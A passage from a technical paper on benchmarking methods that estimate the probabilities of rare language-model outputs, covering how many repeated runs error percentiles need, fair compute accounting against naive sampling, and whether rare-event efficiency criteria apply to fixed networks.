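We can't rank the methods by the error of the mean either, because in every row that error is smaller than its standard error. Another grouping, not in the table, had an error of only 1.0%, but its standard error was about 26%, so the close agreement with the reference was luck. The reference also has a relative error of 28%, because it comes from about 13 hits.

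The standard error can also be far too small when estimates are skewed. In the two-route example, 82% of sets of 20 runs average about 0.2p, with a standard error below 1% of that average. From one of these sets, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the estimator is biased.

The standard deviation over runs is the most informative column in the table. Naive sampling with 14,336 samples has a standard deviation of 2.94 × 10⁻⁵, so four of the five methods varied more than naive sampling. This isn't apparent from the hit rates or the effective sample sizes. However, the standard deviations are uncertain because each comes from only 40 runs of a skewed estimator.

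The rate of zeros is easy to interpret, but it detects only complete misses. The estimator in the two-route example almost never returns zero. Zeros can also go unseen when there are few runs. Liu and colleagues used five runs per method in their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, and a method that returns zero 10% of the time would show no zeros in 59% of sets of five runs.

Methods that move samples at random have their own diagnostics, which check whether the samples move freely. In Parulekar and Liu's splitting runs, the share of accepted moves was close to its target of 0.57, even in runs whose estimates were more than a thousand times too low. In the runs they examined in detail, samples lost most of their dependence on their earlier scores within about 9 to 13 steps, and each level allowed 900. The samples therefore explored the distribution fitted to the activations well, and the more likely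 cause of the underestimates was that this distribution had the wrong tails. On 12 targets from the hex distribution, one estimate was at least a thousand times too low with their default setting, compared with six with thinner tails and 11 with a normal distribution.

Several independent random walks, or chains, can also agree because they have all missed the event. The Gelman–Rubin statistic checks for agreement by comparing the variation between chains with the variation within them. Discussing the trial of Dorman and colleagues' sampler described earlier, Yang and colleagues point out that chains can pass this test without a single hit.

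### How many repeats a percentile needs

Each run has a 5% chance of an error above the true 95th percentile, so the number of such runs among K independent runs follows a binomial distribution. This is true whatever the shape of the error distribution, so the resulting confidence intervals are valid for skewed estimators too. To find an interval, we sort the K errors from largest to smallest.

| Runs K | Chance that every error is below the true 95th percentile | 95% confidence interval for the percentile |
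|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | no upper limit |
| 59 | 4.8% | at most the largest error (one-sided) |
| 100 | 0.6% | from the 10th largest error to the largest |
| 200 | 0.004% | from the 17th largest to the 4th largest |
| 500 | practically 0 | from the 36th largest to the 16th largest |

With 20 runs, even the largest error is often below the 95th percentile, which is the value the researcher wants to measure. With 100 runs, the upper limit of the confidence interval depends on a single run. With 500 runs, the result is reasonably stable, and the interval extends from about the 93rd to the 97th percentile. If log errors are normal and centred on zero, these limits are about 8% below and 11% above the true value. If the errors have a longer tail, the upper limit can be much further away.

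Fewer runs are enough to test whether 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten. A researcher who chose the number of runs in advance can claim this with 95% confidence after 59 runs with no failures, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two.

Running a method 500 times on all 180 targets suggested earlier for each model and distribution would take 5.9 billion model calls at 65,536 calls per run. That is more than Wu and Hilton used for the reference probabilities of one model and distribution. A more affordable protocol divides the work:

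1. Run the method five times on every target, which takes about 59 million calls. Compare the spread over runs with the spread over targets, and count zeros separately because they have no logarithm.
2. Before seeing any results, choose two targets from each power of ten and run the method 500 times on each. This takes about 393 million calls.
3. In each repeat, redo every step that depends on chance, including drawing activations and training a proposal. If 500 training runs are too many, train at least 29 proposals, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one training run in ten. Estimates from the same proposal are not independent, so the K in the table is then the number of proposals.
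4. Include events with several known causes, and check whether the runs that look best by effective sample size have found all of them.
5. Report the number of runs, the rate of zeros, the quantile log error with its confidence interval, and the largest error in each direction. Also give the median and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the signed log error, which show whether a method is usually too high or too low.

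If the first step shows that results vary much less between runs than between targets, as they did for splitting and the decomposition, the researcher can skip the 500 repeats and use the compute for more targets and distributions.

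## Giving every method the same compute budget

Most estimators become more accurate with more compute, so a comparison is only informative if every method gets about the same amount. Papers usually give each method the same number of samples, but one sample may take a single run of the model or several. Some methods also do most of their computation outside the model, and the number of samples doesn't measure that.

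### Four units of cost

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | inputs run through the model | input length, model size, gradients, work outside the model |
| Forward and backward passes | model calls, with gradient computations counted separately | input length, model size, work outside the model |
| Floating-point operations | additions and multiplications anywhere in the method | time spent moving data, steps that must wait for earlier ones |
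| Wall-clock time | everything that takes time on one machine | how the method would run on other hardware or with better code |

A forward pass computes the model's logits from an input. A backward pass computes the gradient of a logit, which measures how a small change in the input or the weights would affect that logit. When a method needs only the gradient with respect to the input, as Wu and Hilton's importance samplers do, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. In training it takes about twice as much as a forward pass, because the gradient with respect to the weights is also needed.

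The choice of unit matters a lot for the splitting method of Parulekar and Liu. It runs the model on 65,536 inputs to collect activations and reuses them for every target, as Quadratic Logit Decomposition does, so the two methods use the same number of model calls. But splitting then moves 2,000 samples through 900 steps at each level, and every step computes the logits of the whole vocabulary for each sample. Each level keeps 40% of the samples, so reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels and 41 million of these evaluations.

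One evaluation takes about 50 million operations, nearly all for multiplying 512 activations by a 512 × 48,262 matrix. A forward pass on a 33-token input takes about 260 million operations on the 1-layer model and 880 million on the 4-layer model, assuming the usual layer design and logits for the last token only. One splitting estimate near 10⁻⁹ therefore uses the same compute as about 8 million calls to the 1-layer model or 2.4 million calls to the 4-layer model. Near 10⁻⁵, the equivalents are about 4.5 million calls to the 1-layer model or 1.3 million to the 4-layer model. Splitting is a poor use of compute at that end of the range, because naive sampling with 1.3 million calls would find about 13 hits at 10⁻⁵, for a relative error of about 27%.

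Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that splitting takes more computation than the decomposition, which may rule out very large sweeps over many targets. They see an advantage over importance sampling in that splitting needs no backward passes through the full model. By the estimate above, though, splitting takes roughly 10 to 60 times as much arithmetic as the position-by-position importance sampler. The gap narrows in deeper models, because the arithmetic in each of splitting's evaluations depends on the model's width and vocabulary but not on the number of layers.

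The unit also affected how they compared ways of moving the samples. They gave an ordinary random walk 1,500 steps and gradient-guided moves only 750, to allow for the extra computation of the gradients. But these are gradients of the fitted activation distribution, which come from a simple formula. Most of the computation goes into the logits, which both kinds of move calculate once per step, so the random walk got nearly twice as much compute. Its best tuning loss was still typically about twice as high, which is stronger evidence for gradient-guided moves than the same result with equal compute would have been.

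Operation counts don't show how much of the work can run in parallel. Naive samples are independent, so a researcher can spread them over any number of machines. Other methods have steps that must run in order. The position-by-position sampler updates its proposal after each of 256 batches, the random-walk sampler takes 3,072 consecutive steps, and splitting takes about 20,700 when the probability is near 10⁻⁹. With enough hardware, naive sampling can finish first even if it does far more arithmetic.

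### Auditing the budget of 65,536 model calls

Wu and Hilton describe their budget as roughly 2¹⁶, or 65,536, model calls per method. The methods used it in quite different ways:

- The position-by-position sampler draws 256 batches of 256 inputs for each target and runs a forward and a backward pass on each input.
- The random-walk sampler runs 32 walks for 3,072 steps each, which is 98,304 model calls. It discards the first 1,024 steps of each walk as burn-in, the period in which the walk is still moving away from its random starting point. This leaves 65,536 samples. Each step also needs a backward pass.
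- Quadratic Logit Decomposition runs 65,536 forward passes once and uses the results for all 256 targets.

Wu and Hilton did not count tuning the importance samplers' temperatures against the budget. With nine temperatures and 100 tokens, tuning took 900 runs for each model, distribution and sampler. If each run used the full budget, tuning used 3.5 times as much compute as the 256 final estimates.

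The table gives the number of passes per target, counting a backward pass as one forward pass. The last two columns apply when a researcher wants estimates for all 256 targets.

| Method | Model calls, one target | Passes, one target | Passes per target, 256 targets | The same, with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 65,536 | 65,536 | 256 | 256 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 65,536 | 65,536 | 256 | 256 |
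| Position-by-position sampler | 65,536 | 131,072 | 131,072 | 591,872 |
| Random-walk sampler | 98,304 | 196,608 | 196,608 | 887,808 |

The figure of 256 passes for the decomposition leaves out the work of comparing each target's logit with all the others for every stored sample. This is quick if the researcher stores every logit, which takes about 13 gigabytes. Recomputing the logits for each target would take as much arithmetic as 12,600 calls to the 1-layer model.

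An equal budget could change which of the two importance samplers does better on the 2-layer model, where the random-walk sampler's average loss was only 0.04 lower. Limiting that sampler to the other's 131,072 passes, with the same burn-in, would halve the number of samples it can use. On the 1-layer model, its loss was already higher despite its larger budget. On the 4-layer model, its loss was 0.44 lower, and halving its samples seems less likely to reverse that.

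The importance samplers used far more compute than the decomposition across all 256 targets combined, but they would probably still outperform it on an equal budget. Wu and Hilton gave the decomposition enough samples for its performance to level off, and it still did worse. However, they ran this test before Parulekar and Liu corrected the bug in the decomposition's code, so the test would be worth repeating.

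Using the same compute budget for every method changes the comparison with naive sampling most. For 256 targets, the position-by-position sampler uses 33.6 million passes, not counting tuning. The same number of naive samples, shared among all the targets, would contain about 336 hits for a target at 10⁻⁵, 34 at 10⁻⁶ and 3 at 10⁻⁷. If the targets are spread evenly on a log scale, and the researcher replaces each zero estimate with the mean probability of the targets estimated at zero, naive sampling would have an average Itakura–Saito loss of about 0.3, compared with 1.37 to 1.92 for the position-by-position sampler, depending on the model. Anyone who wanted all 256 probabilities would do much better with naive sampling.

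Wu and Hilton's convention of counting compute separately for each target is still reasonable, because a developer may care about only one catastrophic output. But that developer can't spread the tuning compute over 256 targets. The 900 tuning runs and the final estimate would take 118 million passes, and that many naive samples would contain about 12 hits for a target with probability 10⁻⁷. The developer could save most of this compute by tuning on fewer tokens or using a default temperature, probably with some loss of accuracy. A fair test would score the sampler with its tuning reduced in one of these ways.

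### A constant guess in place of naive sampling

Wu and Hilton didn't score naive sampling itself. They used the best constant guess as a substitute, on the grounds that every target's probability is below the reciprocal of the budget. For most of the range this is a good approximation. At 10⁻⁷, only 0.7% of naive runs with 65,536 samples contain a hit. At 10⁻⁵, though, the expected number of hits is 0.66, and the chance of at least one is

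1 − e^(−0.66) ≈ 48%.

If naive sampling also gets the compute that the position-by-position sampler spends on backward passes, this chance rises to 73%.

Under Itakura–Saito loss, the best constant is the mean of the targets' true probabilities, p̄, for the same reason that the mean was the best report for an uncertain probability. If the targets have true probabilities p₁, …, p_m, the average loss of this constant is

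ln p̄ − (average of ln pᵢ).

The constant's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the ordinary and the geometric mean of the target probabilities, so it depends only on how widely the targets are spread. For targets spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, it is 2.39.

Calculating p̄ exactly requires the true probabilities, which someone using naive sampling wouldn't have. With many targets, they can estimate p̄ from the samples instead. The number of samples that output any of the 256 targets, divided by 256 times the total number of samples, is an unbiased estimate of p̄. If the targets are evenly spread, about 18 of 65,536 samples output a target. The estimate then has a relative error of 23%, which adds only about 0.03 to the loss. So a constant guess is a realistic baseline for someone with hundreds of targets, but not for someone with one.

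For those hundreds of targets, however, naive sampling can do better than the constant. About 6% of evenly spread targets would have at least one hit, mostly the more common ones. Assigning one value to the targets with hits and another to the rest lowers the expected loss by about 0.15, from 2.39 to about 2.24. Gaussian Logit Difference may therefore be no better than naive sampling. Its average loss was 0.13, 0.09 and 0.14 lower than the constant's on the three models, and Wu and Hilton call it barely better than the constant. The other methods' advantage over the constant is several times larger, so the substitution hardly affects them.

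Running naive sampling takes little extra work, since the decomposition already draws the samples, so a benchmark should report its score beside the constant's.

### Fixing the accuracy and comparing the cost

Comparing methods at a fixed budget shows which is more accurate at that budget, but not how much compute the better one saves. Yang and colleagues instead fix an accuracy and ask how many samples each method needs to reach it. Their main criterion is that 95% of runs must be within a factor of ten of the true probability, a quantile log error of 1.

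For naive sampling, the required number has a simple formula. Let λ = np be the expected number of hits in n samples. If λ is about 3, a single hit gives an estimate of p/3, which is close enough, and an estimate more than ten times too high would take over 30 hits, which practically never happens. A run therefore fails only if it has no hits, with probability e^(−λ). Setting this to 5% gives λ = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so

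n ≈ 3/p.

This criterion is lenient. Getting within a factor of two of the true probability in 95% of runs takes about 11/p samples, and getting a relative error of 10% takes 100/p.

Yang and colleagues report the following results for GPT-2 Small. The event is that three given tokens appear in order in a ten-token reply. The values in the second column come from the formula.

| Reference probability | 2.996/p | Naive samples needed | Samples their method needed | Gain in samples | Gain with training charged |
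|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,157 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
| 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,085 | 28,999 | 256 | 113 | 0.42 |
| 3.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,196 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 | 1.44 |
| 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 520,996 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.55 |
| 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,396,586 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35.3 |

The formula agrees with the reported figures to within about 0.3%, and the remaining differences are consistent with rounding in the published probabilities. The last column is the compute-weighted gain:

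(naive samples × cost per naive sample) / (training cost + samples × cost per sample).

Yang and colleagues measure compute in wall-clock time. At a probability of 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, their method needs 113 times fewer samples than naive sampling, but takes more than twice as long when they include training time.

A biased method may never reach the required accuracy, so the compute it needs could be infinite. When a method had not met the criterion after 256,000 samples, most of them resampled from stored results, Yang and colleagues added simulated naive samples to its estimate until it did, and counted both kinds of sample toward its compute. This keeps every gain finite, but some of the gains at strict accuracy levels partly reflect naive sampling. A paper that does this should mark where the naive samples begin.

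### When training pays for itself

Dividing the number of naive samples by the compute-weighted gain gives the total compute used by Yang and colleagues' method, measured in naive samples. This total is between 68,000 and 69,000 in every row of the table because training always takes the same number of steps and uses nearly all the compute. The method uses the same compute as naive sampling when 3/p is about 68,500, or at a probability of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. For more common events, naive sampling would finish before training did.

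For rarer events, the fixed compute used for training soon becomes small compared with the compute naive sampling needs. For single-token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in ten-token replies, naive sampling needed about 87 million samples on average, while the trained proposal needed 349. That is 250,000 times fewer samples, or about 1,750 times less compute after counting training. Over all 80 single-token events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the median compute-weighted gain was a factor of 5,670.

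These gains rise with rarity mainly because naive sampling needs more samples to estimate rarer events. As long as training uses most of a method's compute, making an event ten times rarer raises the gain about tenfold, even if the method needs somewhat more samples. Yang and colleagues also note that the gain depends on how much compute naive sampling needs. A method's total compute, measured in naive samples, is therefore more informative than the gain when comparing two methods. At that level of rarity, the total was about 50,000 naive samples for ten-token replies and 97,000 for fifty-token replies. It roughly doubled for the longer replies even though each total is measured in naive samples of the same length as the replies.

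Sharing a trained proposal among several events reduces the compute needed per event. If naive sampling has to start again for each event, sharing also raises the compute-weighted gain. For events with probability 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, the gain would rise from 0.42 to about 1.3 with three events and about 4 with ten. But if all ten events concern replies to the same prompt, the researcher can check the same 28,999 naive replies for each event, and the gain stays near 0.4.

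Sharing therefore helps only when naive samples can't be reused, such as for a new prompt or a new version of the model. Yang and colleagues used one prompt per model, so their results don't show whether a proposal trained for one prompt would work for another.

Suppose a method uses as much compute per target as C naive samples, and the same naive samples can serve all the targets. The method then uses less compute than naive sampling only if there are fewer than 3/(pC) targets of probability p. For the position-by-position sampler, C is 131,072 without tuning, so the limit is about two targets at 10⁻⁵, 230 at 10⁻⁷ and 23,000 at 10⁻⁹, even assuming that the sampler always comes within a factor of ten of the true probability. For single-token events in ten-token replies from GPT-2 Small, training a separate proposal for every token in the vocabulary would take as much compute as about 2.5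 billion naive replies, close to the 3 billion that naive sampling needs to cover every token with probability of at least 10⁻⁹.

When comparing two sophisticated methods, a researcher can guard against unfair accounting by giving the rival method more compute. Yang and colleagues gave Dorman and colleagues' sampler 1.38 times the total compute they used for their own estimate, including training. A smaller budget therefore can't explain why that sampler found no hits for the rarest targets.

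### Matching sampling at equal compute

Hilton has proposed that methods that use a model's internals should be at least as accurate as sampling when given the same compute. This standard is stricter than beating naive sampling at one chosen budget. Parulekar and Liu mention work on wide random networks that outperforms sampling, but their own experiments do not compare splitting with naive sampling at equal compute.

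The standard is easy to meet at small budgets under squared error, because naive sampling with fewer than 1/p samples has a larger mean squared error than a method that always returns zero. A test of the standard has to include budgets well above 1/p samples or use a loss that heavily penalizes estimates of zero.

The standard is hard to meet at large budgets, because naive sampling's error eventually shrinks below any fixed bias. Naive sampling has a relative error of 1/√(np), so it overtakes a method that is always 20% off once n exceeds 25/p. Quadratic Logit Decomposition fails to meet the standard for this reason. A method could meet it by switching to naive sampling once sampling has found enough hits, but it would then offer no improvement over sampling. The most important budgets range from well below 1/p to about 100/p, where naive sampling first becomes accurate.

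The comparison also depends on whether "equal compute" includes one-off work on the model, such as collecting activations or fitting a distribution to them. Almost any method that studies the model's internals would look bad if all of this work counted toward its first estimate, but if none of it counted, a method could store a huge naive sample in advance without using any of its budget. A reasonable compromise is to report the compute used for the first estimate and for each later one, and to let naive sampling reuse its samples under the same rules.

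### A template for reporting cost

A paper should fill in one column of the following table for each method, including naive sampling. The example column is for Wu and Hilton's position-by-position sampler with 256 targets.

| Entry | Position-by-position sampler |
|---|---|
| One-off cost for each model and input distribution, before tuning | none |
| Cost of each estimate, including any training and burn-in | 65,536 forward and 65,536 backward passes |
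| Number of consecutive steps | 256 |
| Tuning runs | 900, or 3.5 per target |
| Use of known probabilities | to choose the temperature, and to fit the correction to the estimates |
| Naive samples for the same compute, one target, without tuning | 131,072 |
| The same, one target, with tuning | 118 million |
| The same, all targets, without tuning | 33.6 million |
| The same, all targets, with tuning | 152 million |

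The paper should also report the wall-clock time, hardware and batch size, and the number of floating-point operations if the method does much work outside the model. The researcher should then run naive sampling at each of the last four budgets, or simulate it by drawing the number of hits from a binomial distribution with the reference probability. The simulation takes almost no compute and shows, for each power of ten in probability, whether the method was worth using.

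## Whether asymptotic efficiency criteria apply to a fixed network

The gain over naive sampling usually grows as events become rarer, so a result at one probability is a poor guide to results at another. Specialists in rare-event simulation therefore prove how fast an estimator's error grows as an event's probability tends to zero. Their two standard criteria, bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency, require an infinite sequence of increasingly rare events. A trained network with a fixed list of target outputs doesn't provide such a sequence, so a researcher has to construct one before applying the criteria. Whether an estimator meets them can depend on which sequence the researcher chooses.

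### Two criteria for ever rarer events

L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, label events with a rarity parameter ε, and the probability p(ε) falls to zero as ε does. For each ε, a single draw gives a nonnegative result Y(ε) with mean p(ε). If the draw hits the event, Y(ε) is 1 in naive sampling and the draw's weight in importance sampling. Otherwise, Y(ε) is 0 in both.

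An estimator has bounded relative error if

lim sup σ(ε)/p(ε) < ∞ as ε → 0,

where σ(ε) is the standard deviation of Y(ε). The number of samples needed for a given accuracy then stays below a fixed limit, however rare the event. An estimator is logarithmically efficient if

lim ln E[Y(ε)²] / (2 ln p(ε)) = 1 as ε → 0.

The ratio log E[Y²] / log p² can't exceed 1, because the mean square E[Y²] is never below p² and both logarithms are negative. In naive sampling Y² equals Y, so the mean square is p and the ratio is 1/2. If the ratio tends to 1 as p goes to 0, E[Y²]/p² can still grow, but only more slowly than any positive power of 1/p.

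The overflowing queue is an example of bounded relative error. With the arrival and departure probabilities swapped, every path that reaches length N has the same weight, and slightly more than half of the draws reach it. The relative variance is 1 − 2¹⁻ᴺ, which is below 1 for every N, so with 65,536 draws the relative error is at most 0.39%, whether p is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. According to L'Ecuyer and colleagues, the best available estimators in many applications, including queueing and finance, are only logarithmically efficient.

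Both criteria ignore computing time. Multilevel splitting, for example, needs more levels as p falls, so each run takes longer. The usual remedy is to multiply the variance by the expected computing time of a draw. L'Ecuyer and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the running time is random, because the chance of finishing one draw within a fixed time limit may still tend to zero.

They also show that neither criterion guarantees a reliable estimate of the variance, because the reliability of that estimate depends on the fourth moment of Y. Comparing two estimators by their measured variances may therefore take a huge number of runs, even if both have bounded relative error. To cover such cases, they define a stronger property for each order k, which requires E[Yᵏ]/pᵏ to stay bounded.

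### A normal tail with a shifted sampling mean

The simplest estimator that meets one criterion but not the other estimates the tail of a normal distribution. The event is u ≥ β for a standard normal u, so p = Φ(−β), as for the flat boundary. The importance sampler draws u from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation 1, so half of its draws are hits. A draw has the weight exp(β²/2 − βu), and the mean square of the weighted hits is

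E[Y²] = ∫ exp(β²/2 − βu) φ(u) du, for u from β to ∞, = e^(β²) · Φ(−2β),

where φ is the standard normal density. For large x, Φ(−x) is close to φ(x)/x. Using this for both Φ(−2β) and p gives

E[Y²]/p² ≈ β√(π/2).

The relative variance is this ratio minus 1. It grows without limit as p shrinks, so the estimator doesn't have bounded relative error. But β grows only about as fast as √(2 ln(1/p)), which is slower than any positive power of 1/p, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. The table uses the exact formula.

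| p | β | Relative variance per sample | Relative error with 65,536 samples | Samples for a relative error of 10% | Naive samples for the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.7% | 350 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 5.4 | 0.9% | 540 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00 | 6.9 | 1.0% | 690 | 10¹¹ |

The relative variance doubles between p = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁹ and doesn't double again until p is about 2 × 10⁻³¹, so the lack of bounded relative error makes almost no practical difference here. By comparison, naive sampling with 65,536 samples has a relative error of about 12,000% at p = 10⁻⁹.

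### A second route to the event

The shift to β follows a general recipe. Large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, identifies the most likely way for the event to happen, and the sampler makes that way common. *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) proves that this recipe can fail badly. As the event becomes rarer, the variance falls more slowly than under naive sampling in some of the paper's examples, and in others it grows or is infinite. The events in these examples can happen in more than one way, and the recipe neglects the less likely ones.

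A small change to the normal tail reproduces the effect. Let the event also occur when u ≤ −cβ, for some c greater than 1, and keep sampling around β. The second route adds e^(β²) · Φ(−(c − 1)β) to the mean square. Comparing exponents shows how the result depends on c:

- If c is below 3, the estimator is no longer logarithmically efficient.
- If c is below about 2.73, its variance falls more slowly than that of naive sampling.
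- If c is below about 2.41, its variance grows as the event becomes rarer.

When c = 2 and p = 10⁻⁶, the second route contributes only about 10⁻²¹ to p, but the relative variance is 6.5 × 10¹⁵, compared with 10⁶ for naive sampling. This variance comes from draws below −9.5, which have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ under the shifted distribution. In practice, every run will therefore miss the second route, and with 65,536 samples the estimate is still within a few per cent of p.

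If the second route were at −β, it would account for half of p, and almost every run would return about p/2. Logarithmic efficiency fails in both cases, although the estimator is excellent in one and too low by a factor of two in the other. L'Ecuyer and colleagues describe a weaker criterion, proposed by Boots and Shahabuddin in 2000, that distinguishes the two cases. It lets the researcher leave out part of the event before checking for logarithmic efficiency, provided that the probability of this part is small relative to that of the whole event.

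Drawing half of the samples around each route, and computing the weights from the mixture, restores logarithmic efficiency. This requires knowing that the second route exists, which is easy for a normal variable but hard for a neural network. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) notes that efficient samplers are not easy to construct even in classical applications, and therefore studies how importance samplers behave when the sampling distribution may not be optimal. This is the more realistic case for language models.

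### Why a fixed list of targets has no limit

Bounded relative error is trivial to satisfy on a finite list of targets. The rarest target in Wu and Hilton's test set has a reference probability of 1.16 × 10⁻⁹, so naive sampling would satisfy the criterion with a fixed bound of about 29,000 on its relative error per sample.

Adding more targets doesn't make asymptotic efficiency criteria apply to a fixed network. There are finitely many possible inputs of a fixed length, so any event with nonzero probability is at least as likely as the least likely input. This lower bound is extremely small for long prompts with a large vocabulary, but it still prevents the probabilities from tending to zero. To apply the criteria, a researcher has to change the event, the length of the text or the network.

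For a single-token target, let Δ(x) be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The model outputs the target when Δ(x) > 0. Replacing 0 with a threshold t gives a family of events that become rarer as t rises, while the model, the inputs and the target stay the same. For a suitable target, some of these events, such as Δ(x) > −10, are common enough to check the estimator against naive sampling.

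However, the family ends at the largest margin any input has, because p is exactly zero for any higher threshold. The inputs that matter at a low threshold may differ from those that matter at zero, as in the engineering problem with two unequal regions. A proof of efficiency would require a formula for the tail of Δ, which nobody has for a trained language model. Many failures, such as an agent deleting important data, have no margin. Yang and colleagues explain that a useful score would need informative values for partial outputs and for completed outputs in which nothing went wrong.

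**Longer outputs.** A classical example of a rare event is the average of many independent random variables exceeding a fixed level, which becomes rarer as the number of variables grows. L'Ecuyer and colleagues explain that applying the same shift to every variable gives logarithmic efficiency but not bounded relative error, whereas a sampler that adjusts each step to the running total can achieve both. For a language model, the corresponding event could be that the average toxicity score over L tokens exceeds a cutoff. Other events, such as a given token appearing anywhere in the output, become more common with length, so longer outputs can't provide the sequence of increasingly rare events that the criteria require.

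Even where length does make the event rarer, logarithmic efficiency is a very strict requirement. In the earlier example, every draw is a hit and the log ratio at each token varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the mean square of the weights is e^(0.09L) times p². If p falls tenfold with every ten tokens, this factor equals p^(−0.39), a power of 1/p, so the estimator fails both criteria. Yet at 90 tokens, where p is 10⁻⁹, it needs only about 330,000 samples for a relative error of 10%, about 300,000 times fewer than naive sampling. The estimator would pass only if the mismatch per token shrank towards zero as the text grew longer.

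A sampler with no mismatch would multiply each next-token probability by the probability of the event given the tokens up to and including that one, then divide by the probability of the event given only the earlier tokens. For the first token, however, the divisor is p itself, the probability being estimated.

### Wider networks

The third option is to let the network's width grow. There is a proof for this case, but it is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, though Hilton is a co-author of this paper too.) They draw the weights at random once, then estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

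Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants of the activations instead of running inputs through the network. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input is nearly normal and the higher cumulants are small. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/wᴷ, where w is the width.

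The theorems cover a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. To reach a root-mean-square error of δ, naive sampling needs about 1/δ² passes of about w² operations each, or w²/δ² in total. The basic method takes the same time up to a constant factor. A faster version takes time proportional to w/δ², a factor of w less, if δ² is at most of order 1/w². For both methods, δ can't shrink faster than every power of 1/w, and the error is averaged over random weights.

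These theorems bound the absolute error, which is a weak guarantee for rare events. Estimating a probability p with a relative error of r requires δ = rp, so the faster version would take time proportional to w/(r²p²). Naive sampling takes time proportional to w²/(r²p), because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is only about p. Even if the theorem extended to yes-or-no outputs, it would therefore guarantee an advantage only for p above roughly 1/w, or 0.4% at a width of 256.

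The method did much better than that in experiments. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that output 1 if a unit's input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, and the method tracked cumulants up to order 3. It used about as many operations as naive sampling with N = 5,695 samples, which makes 1/N equal to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, the method's relative error was below 30%, whereas naive sampling has an error of about 1,000%. Naive sampling would need about 1,100 times as many samples to reach 30%.

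Comparisons with other baselines show where the improvement comes from. One baseline estimated the mean and variance of the unit's input from samples and computed the probability from the tail of the matching normal distribution, much like Gaussian Logit Difference. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. A second baseline also estimated the third cumulant from samples. It did better than the first but worse than cumulant propagation, which computes that cumulant more accurately.

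Cumulant propagation beat all the baselines until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At small enough probabilities, no method did much better than always answering zero. The theorem describes what happens as the width grows, while in this experiment p falls at a fixed width and the relative error gets worse. Cumulant propagation is deterministic, so its error is all bias. Strictly, neither efficiency criterion applies to it, because both assume an unbiased estimator.

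The advantage over sampling also shrinks with depth. When estimating ordinary averages at width 256, the faster versions reduced the mean squared error by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants of order 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage was generally smaller in wall-clock time. Wu and colleagues say that the method has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation. They also leave open whether any such method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the permitted error tends to zero, which is the situation of a user who wants ever better estimates for one network.

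### Measuring a slope instead

A researcher with a fixed network can still measure how the required number of samples, n, grows as p shrinks over the available range. If n is roughly proportional to p^(−s), then s is the slope of log n plotted against log(1/p). Naive sampling has a slope of 1, and an estimator with bounded relative error has a slope of about 0. If an unbiased estimator followed such a power law indefinitely, the ratio in the definition of logarithmic efficiency would be 1 − s/2.

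Wu and Hilton work out idealised slopes for Quadratic Logit Decomposition. They suppose that its two parts, a and b, are independent standard normal variables, and that the model outputs the target when

αa + √(1 − α²) · b > t.

With n samples, the largest a and the largest b are both about √(2 ln n). Because the method pairs every a with every b, its most extreme synthetic sample reaches about (α + √(1 − α²)) · √(2 ln n). Setting this equal to t, and using p ≈ e^(−t²/2), gives

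n ≈ p^(−1/(α + √(1 − α²))²).

An even split between a and b gives p^(−1/2). If b counts twice as much as a, the exponent is −5/9. If a is one average direction among the 512 in Wu and Hilton's models, α² is 1/512 and the exponent is about −0.92, barely better than naive sampling, so the method has to choose its direction carefully.

| Split between the two parts | Slope | Samples at 10⁻³ | Samples at 10⁻⁶ | Samples at 10⁻⁹ |
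|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one part (same as naive sampling) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| One average direction of 512 | 0.92 | 570 | 330,000 | 190 million |
| One part counts twice as much | 0.56 | 46 | 2,200 | 100,000 |
| Even | 0.50 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

At 10⁻⁹, the budget of 65,536 samples is enough to get a positive estimate consistently with an even split, but slightly too small with the two-to-one split. An accurate estimate takes more samples, and these figures assume independence. The real method is biased, so for some targets no number of samples would reach a given accuracy. A paper should report the share of such targets in each band of probabilities next to the slope, since leaving those targets out would make the slope look better than it is.

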